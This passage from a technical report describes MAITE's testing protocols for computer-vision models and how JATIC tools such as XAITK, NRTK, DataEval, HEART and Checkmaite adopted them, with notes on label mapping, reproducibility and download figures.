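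If the dataset uses COCO's original numbers, as Faster R-CNN does, all five of YOLOv8's boxes count as errors, because 0 isn't a class in COCO and 5 means an aeroplane. Adding 1 to each of YOLOv8's labels would fix the labels for people and buses but not for every class, because COCO's numbering has gaps. A tie, which appears in the guide's other photograph, is 27 in YOLOv8 and 32 in Faster R-CNN.

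The reliable solution is to match labels by name. A wrapper can look up label 27 in the model's `index2label`, find "tie", and replace 27 with the dataset's number for "tie". However, `index2label` is optional, though MIT calls it "highly recommended", and `evaluate` has no argument for such a translation.

### Supplied wrappers

MAITE includes three wrappers in a part of the library called `interop`. Two are for TorchMetrics, which offers more than 100 metrics for PyTorch, according to Lightning AI's *Welcome to TorchMetrics*. MAITE's developers modelled their Metric protocol partly on TorchMetrics, so TorchMetrics metrics already have the `update`, `compute` and `reset` methods, and the wrappers mainly convert the data.

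The detection wrapper supports mAP for boxes and four versions of IoU. The classification wrapper excludes metrics that need extra arguments or data in other shapes, according to MIT's *maite.interop.metrics.torchmetrics.TMClassificationMetric*. Both let the tester pass a function that changes the output, for example to keep only one of the many numbers mAP produces.

The third wrapper is for YOLO detectors, but it supports only YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 from the company Ultralytics. MIT's *models.yolo.YoloObjectDetector* recommends it for "basic use cases". The wrapper lets the tester adjust the model's own settings, such as the minimum confidence for a box.

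For anything else, the tester has to find or write a wrapper. MIT's guide shows that this can take about 30 lines of code. Its YOLO wrapper moves the colour channels to the end of each image, runs the model and copies the boxes, labels and scores into a MAITE target. But if the model returned no box object for an image, the wrapper would skip that image, and every later prediction in the batch would be matched to the wrong image.

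### Repeating an evaluation

MAITE's documentation acknowledges the lack of a standard for building and recording pipelines, and the results of `evaluate` show this gap. In the accuracy example, `compute` returns only `{"accuracy": 0.75}`, with no record of the model, dataset, software versions or settings.

The `id` of each component can fill part of the gap, but the component's author can choose any text for it. In the detection tutorial, a dataset of four photographs has the `id` "COCO Detection Dataset", and in the classification tutorial, a dataset of 256 pictures has the `id` "CIFAR-10". Someone who found only these names next to a score would probably assume the tester had used the full datasets.

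Random augmentations also need to be recorded. `evaluate` has no setting for a random seed, the starting number that makes a computer repeat the same random choices. The detection tutorial doesn't set one either, so its score of 0.2338 may change slightly between runs.

The tutorial lists the exact versions of most of the libraries it uses, but not the version of MAITE. This matters because the `update` method of the tutorial's metric takes only predictions and targets, while the current protocol also requires metadata. Anyone who repeats the test today must either install an old version of MAITE or change the code. Until MAITE has a common standard for records of test runs, each team has to keep its own or use an application that stores them, such as Checkmaite.

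## How JATIC's tools have adopted MAITE

At least four of JATIC's testing tools work with MAITE's protocols, as do a collection of ready-made datasets and the application Checkmaite. Some developers already had users when they adopted MAITE, so they had to choose between changing their software's interface and adding a wrapper.

| Tool | Developer | Purpose | Connection to MAITE |
|---|---|---|---|
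| XAITK | Kitware | Shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction | Takes Datasets and Models through wrappers |
| NRTK | Kitware | Simulates rain, haze and other poor conditions | Supplies Augmentations through wrappers |
| DataEval | ARiA | Finds problems in datasets | Takes Datasets directly |
| maite-datasets | ARiA | Provides ready-made datasets | Supplies Datasets directly |
| HEART | IBM | Attacks models with manipulated images | Takes Models and wraps them for its attacks |
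| Checkmaite | OpenTeams | Runs several tools from one interface | Takes Datasets, Models and Metrics directly |

### XAITK

The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) produces saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. It grew out of a programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. XAITK covers random parts of a photograph, runs the model again and measures how the prediction changes. If a detector fails to detect a truck whenever XAITK covers the wheels, the wheels get a high score on the map.

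This method works with any model because XAITK uses only the model's predictions. However, it is slow because the model has to process every covered version of an image, and a useful map may require 1,000 or more versions, according to OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*. At 50 milliseconds per prediction, 1,000 versions take 50 seconds.

XAITK originally accepted only object detectors that followed the interface defined by the smqtk-detection library. XAITK's *Protocols* describes two ways the developers explored to support MAITE. One was to replace XAITK's interface with MAITE's protocol. The other was to write a wrapper that gives a MAITE detector the interface XAITK already accepted.

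The developers chose the wrapper, which does little except rearrange data. Replacing the interface seemed fairly easy, since MAITE's detector protocol was mostly modelled on smqtk-detection, but it would have required changes to smqtk-detection too and broken the programs that people had already built on XAITK. The developers thought direct adoption would probably be smoother for users of a younger library or one with looser types.

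Image classifiers were harder, because MAITE allowed them to return either logits or probabilities. Logits are a model's raw scores, which can be any number. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. For example, the logits [2, 1, 0] become the probabilities [0.67, 0.24, 0.09].

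XAITK needs probabilities, so its wrapper has to determine whether the scores it receives are already probabilities. A mistake would be easy to overlook. If a tool applies softmax to the probabilities [0.1, 0.7, 0.2], it gets about [0.25, 0.46, 0.28]. The same class still has the highest score, but the confidence is much lower, and a saliency map depends on how that confidence changes.

The developers also found that models returned different types of array. In their example, a classifier from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, accepted NumPy arrays but returned PyTorch tensors. Every tool would have to handle several array types, and the developers warned that writing separate conversion code for each tool would probably reduce interoperability. They wanted MAITE to convert in both directions, but they weren't sure it should convert automatically, because some users might want to keep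 working with tensors.

Their account appears to describe the protocols from before the March 2024 redesign. Later versions of MAITE largely solve the array-type problem, because a tool can now call `np.asarray` on any prediction that isn't in GPU memory.

Version 0.8.0 dropped the rule that values must be positive and add up to 1, so the uncertainty about logits remains. OpenTeams narrows the choice for models used in Checkmaite by requiring "pseudo-probabilities" for classifiers.

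XAITK's developers have kept the wrapper approach. The wrappers are in a separate package, xaitk-jatic, and people who use XAITK without MAITE can ignore them. The package also has a function that takes a MAITE dataset and detector and generates saliency maps for the whole dataset.

### NRTK

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) grew out of Kitware's research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. NRTK's term for an alteration such as rain or blur is a perturber. A perturber changes one image at a time, whereas a MAITE Augmentation receives a whole batch with its targets and metadata. NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* lists two wrapper classes that bridge this difference, one for image classification and one for object detection. A tester can create a rain augmentation with one statement:

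```python
rain = MAITEObjectDetectionAugmentation(
    augment=WaterDropletPerturber(size_range=[1.0, 2.0], num_drops=100, seed=0),
    augment_id="rain-100",
)
```

She can then pass `rain` to `evaluate`. The fixed seed puts the droplets in the same places every time, so she can repeat the test exactly.

Some alterations need more information than the image contains. To simulate atmospheric turbulence, for example, NRTK needs the distance on the ground that one pixel covers. Its developers estimate this by dividing the average height of a person, 1.7 metres, by the height of people in the photograph, 58 pixels. They store the result, about 3 centimetres, in the image's metadata, which MAITE passes to the augmentation.

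NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* links to eleven notebooks, which are documents that combine code with explanations and results. One simulates fog or haze, so the tester in the fog example would not have to write her own augmentation.

NRTK's *Demonstrating Rain/Water Droplet Perturbations* tests YOLO11n, a small detector, on one drone photograph from the VisDrone collection. On the clean photograph, the detector finds 5 people, 15 cars, 1 motorcycle and 2 trucks. The demonstration uses these 23 detections as the correct answers. It then calls `evaluate` 21 times, with 0 to 400 water droplets in steps of 20, and calculates mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

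The score falls almost linearly as the number of droplets rises. The detector still finds people better than other objects, and its scores for trucks and the motorcycle fall the most. With 180 droplets, it misses a person who is fully visible but surrounded by blur. NRTK's *Demonstrating Atmospheric Turbulence Perturbations* applies the same method to 30 levels of turbulence, and mAP falls from 1.0 on the unchanged photograph to about 0 near the highest level.

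Since the correct answers come from the detector itself, these tests measure its consistency rather than its accuracy. If the detector misses a car in the clean photograph but finds it in the rainy one, the metric counts an error. The tests also use a single photograph with few objects. mAP weights the four classes equally, so missing the only motorcycle lowers a perfect score to 0.75.

Before the rain test, the developers check their setup with zero droplets. The score should be 1.0, but it is 0.977. They don't explain the difference, but it is consistent with the detector missing one of the 15 cars and getting everything else right. The detector would then find 93% of the cars and lose credit only at the 100% level, one of the metric's eleven recall levels. The average over the four classes would be (10/11 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.977. The turbulence test scores exactly 1.0 on the same check,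 so the rain perturber may change the image slightly even without droplets.

The notebooks also show how much wrapper code MAITE still leaves to its users. MAITE's own YOLO wrapper doesn't support YOLO11n, so NRTK's developers wrote another one. They copied the metric's wrapper from MAITE's detection tutorial, although MAITE has included a ready-made wrapper for detection metrics since version 0.8.1. They gave both the model and the metric the `id` "0", which they describe in the code as dummy metadata to pass type checking.

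The dataset has another hidden condition, the order of the colour channels. YOLO takes blue, green, red, so the developers store the photograph that way. A model that takes red first could use the same dataset without a type error, but it would process red objects as blue.

### DataEval and maite-datasets

DataEval analyses datasets, often before anyone tests a model on them. It finds duplicates, outliers and unbalanced classes, and it measures drift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

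DataEval's developers moved to MAITE's formats gradually, according to the tool's changelog. In version 0.63.0, they added their own `ArrayLike` protocol to accept arrays from PyTorch and TensorFlow. In version 0.78.0, they converted DataEval's bundled datasets to MAITE's formats, including MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In version 0.84.1, they switched to the `ArrayLike` type that MAITE shares with NumPy.

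In version 0.86.1, the developers had to convert the box corners in MILCO, a set of sonar images of objects that resemble sea mines, to comply with MAITE. In version 0.87.0, they fixed the metadata of individual items in their datasets for the same reason. They also removed the datasets from the main package in that version.

Developers at ARiA now provide ready-made datasets for image classification and object detection in a separate package, maite-datasets. According to PyPI, they published it on 12 June 2025 and had reached version 0.0.12 by 9 March 2026. Testers can use these datasets with any tool that accepts a MAITE Dataset, with or without DataEval.

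In 2026 the developers extended DataEval to multi-object tracking. The release candidate for version 1.1.0 can calculate statistics for each track (the path of one object through a video), which requires MAITE 0.9.4 or later. The developers also added MAITE's `predict` for analyses that depend on a model's predictions, such as detecting drift by a rise in the model's uncertainty.

The same preview replaces "internal mirrors" with imports from MAITE. Until then, DataEval apparently had its own copies of MAITE's definitions. Structural typing allows such copies, because a dataset that fits a copied protocol also fits the original. But someone has to update the copies whenever MAITE changes, while imports match the installed version.

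A bug fix in the preview addressed code in DataEval that sliced datasets, which means requesting several items at once, as in `dataset[0:10]`. MAITE's Dataset protocol guarantees access to only one item at a time, so a dataset could follow the protocol and still fail in DataEval.

### HEART

HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) tests whether an attacker could fool a model, for example by placing a printed patch in the scene. It is a selection of methods from a larger open-source library, and IBM publishes the code. The documentation lists alignment with MAITE's protocols among HEART's benefits. According to HEART's PyPI page, the tool wraps the model under test in an "estimator" to make it compatible with the attacks and metrics.

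When MAITE broke compatibility in version 0.5.0, HEART's developers had to rework the library's estimators, attacks, metrics and graphical application, along with all its notebooks, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *heart library*. Another advantage of wrappers, the approach XAITK's developers chose, is that they can limit such work to a small part of a tool.

### Checkmaite

Checkmaite offers tests from several JATIC tools in one place. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists NRTK, XAITK and four functions from DataEval. Those functions clean data, check for bias, detect drift and estimate the lowest error any model could achieve on a dataset. The list doesn't include HEART, another JATIC tool.

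Each test in Checkmaite is a "capability" with a `run` method. To make saliency maps, for example, a tester loads a MAITE dataset and model, chooses XAITK's settings and calls `run`. She can use the same dataset and model in a robustness test with NRTK, which also needs a metric, according to OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial*. People who don't want to write code can select the tools, models and datasets in a graphical interface and click "Run Analysis".

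To combine the tools, OpenTeams had to add rules about metrics. A MAITE metric returns a dictionary that may contain many numbers, and nothing identifies the most important one. Checkmaite therefore requires metrics to have a `return_key` attribute, which names the main score. A robustness test can then plot that score regardless of how the metric works.

MAITE also doesn't require metrics to provide a score for each image. A tool that needs per-image scores, perhaps to find the images where a model does worst, has to treat each image as a separate dataset and run the metric on it.

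OpenTeams' *The Analytics Store* describes a database where Checkmaite can save results. The database stores summary figures, such as accuracy or the share of duplicates, in one table per capability. Another table records which dataset, model and metric each run used. The tables are in Parquet, a common file format, so analysts can query them without Python. They could check, for example, whether models score lower on datasets with many outliers.

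Such a query matches results by the dataset's `id`, so if two testers give different datasets the same `id`, it combines results that don't belong together. The database also leaves out the detailed results for individual images, so it can't replace a full record of a test.

In May 2026, OpenTeams still listed storage in the database systems DuckDB and Postgres as future work for Checkmaite. Several parts of Checkmaite's graphical and Python workflows are also under active development, according to OpenTeams' *Workflows*.

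### Evidence of use

Download figures give a rough idea of the interest in MAITE. The following counts come from Anaconda's *maite* page as it stood on 17 June 2026. They cover conda-forge, a community collection of packages for the conda installer:

| MAITE version | Added to conda-forge | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5.0 | 10 May 2024 | 1,500 |
| 0.6.0 | 21 June 2024 | 5,600 |
| 0.6.1 | 17 October 2024 | 4,100 |
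| 0.7.1 | 29 January 2025 | 2,500 |
| 0.7.3 | 8 April 2025 | 3,300 |
| 0.8.1 | 14 May 2025 | 1,400 |
| 0.8.2 | 4 August 2025 | 1,800 |
| 0.9.0 | 26 September 2025 | 631 |
| 0.9.2 | 19 December 2025 | 570 |
| 0.9.4 | About 31 May 2026 | 131 |

The total is about 21,500 downloads, but the number of users is probably much smaller. Developers often test software automatically after every change, and each test can download MAITE again. Automated copying of whole package collections also adds downloads. The figures may also miss some users, because they exclude PyPI and because a military network may download a package once and share it with many testers.

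The falling download numbers aren't proof of declining interest, because version 0.6.0 had been available for two years and version 0.9.4 for about 17 days. Still, version 0.9.0 had only 631 downloads after almost nine months, so there is no sign of rapid growth on conda-forge.

The tools' developers keep up with new versions of MAITE. XAITK's package supports MAITE 0.9.2, according to its release notes, *0.8.1*, and NRTK's developers ran the rain and turbulence notebooks with version 0.9.5. The release notes of XAITK and DataEval have no dates, so it's hard to tell how quickly the developers adopt each version. A tester who wants several tools in one Python installation needs a version of MAITE that all of them accept.

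There appears to be no public account of a military programme using MAITE to test a particular system. The closest evidence is in DataEval's changelog, where the developers mention improving the documentation after feedback from NAWCAD, the Navy's aircraft research and testing centre. That was in version 0.76.0, before they converted their datasets to MAITE's formats, so it is evidence of military interest in DataEval rather than in MAITE. Kitware received a one-year award of $2.2 million for its work on XAITK and NRTK, and describes more operational use and wider adoption across the department as goals of that work.

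There is no clear sign that any tool developed outside JATIC uses the protocols. Two newer packages, datamaite (for loading and checking datasets) and modelmaite (for wrapping models), appear on PyPI in the same list of projects as Checkmaite, so they probably come from the same developers.
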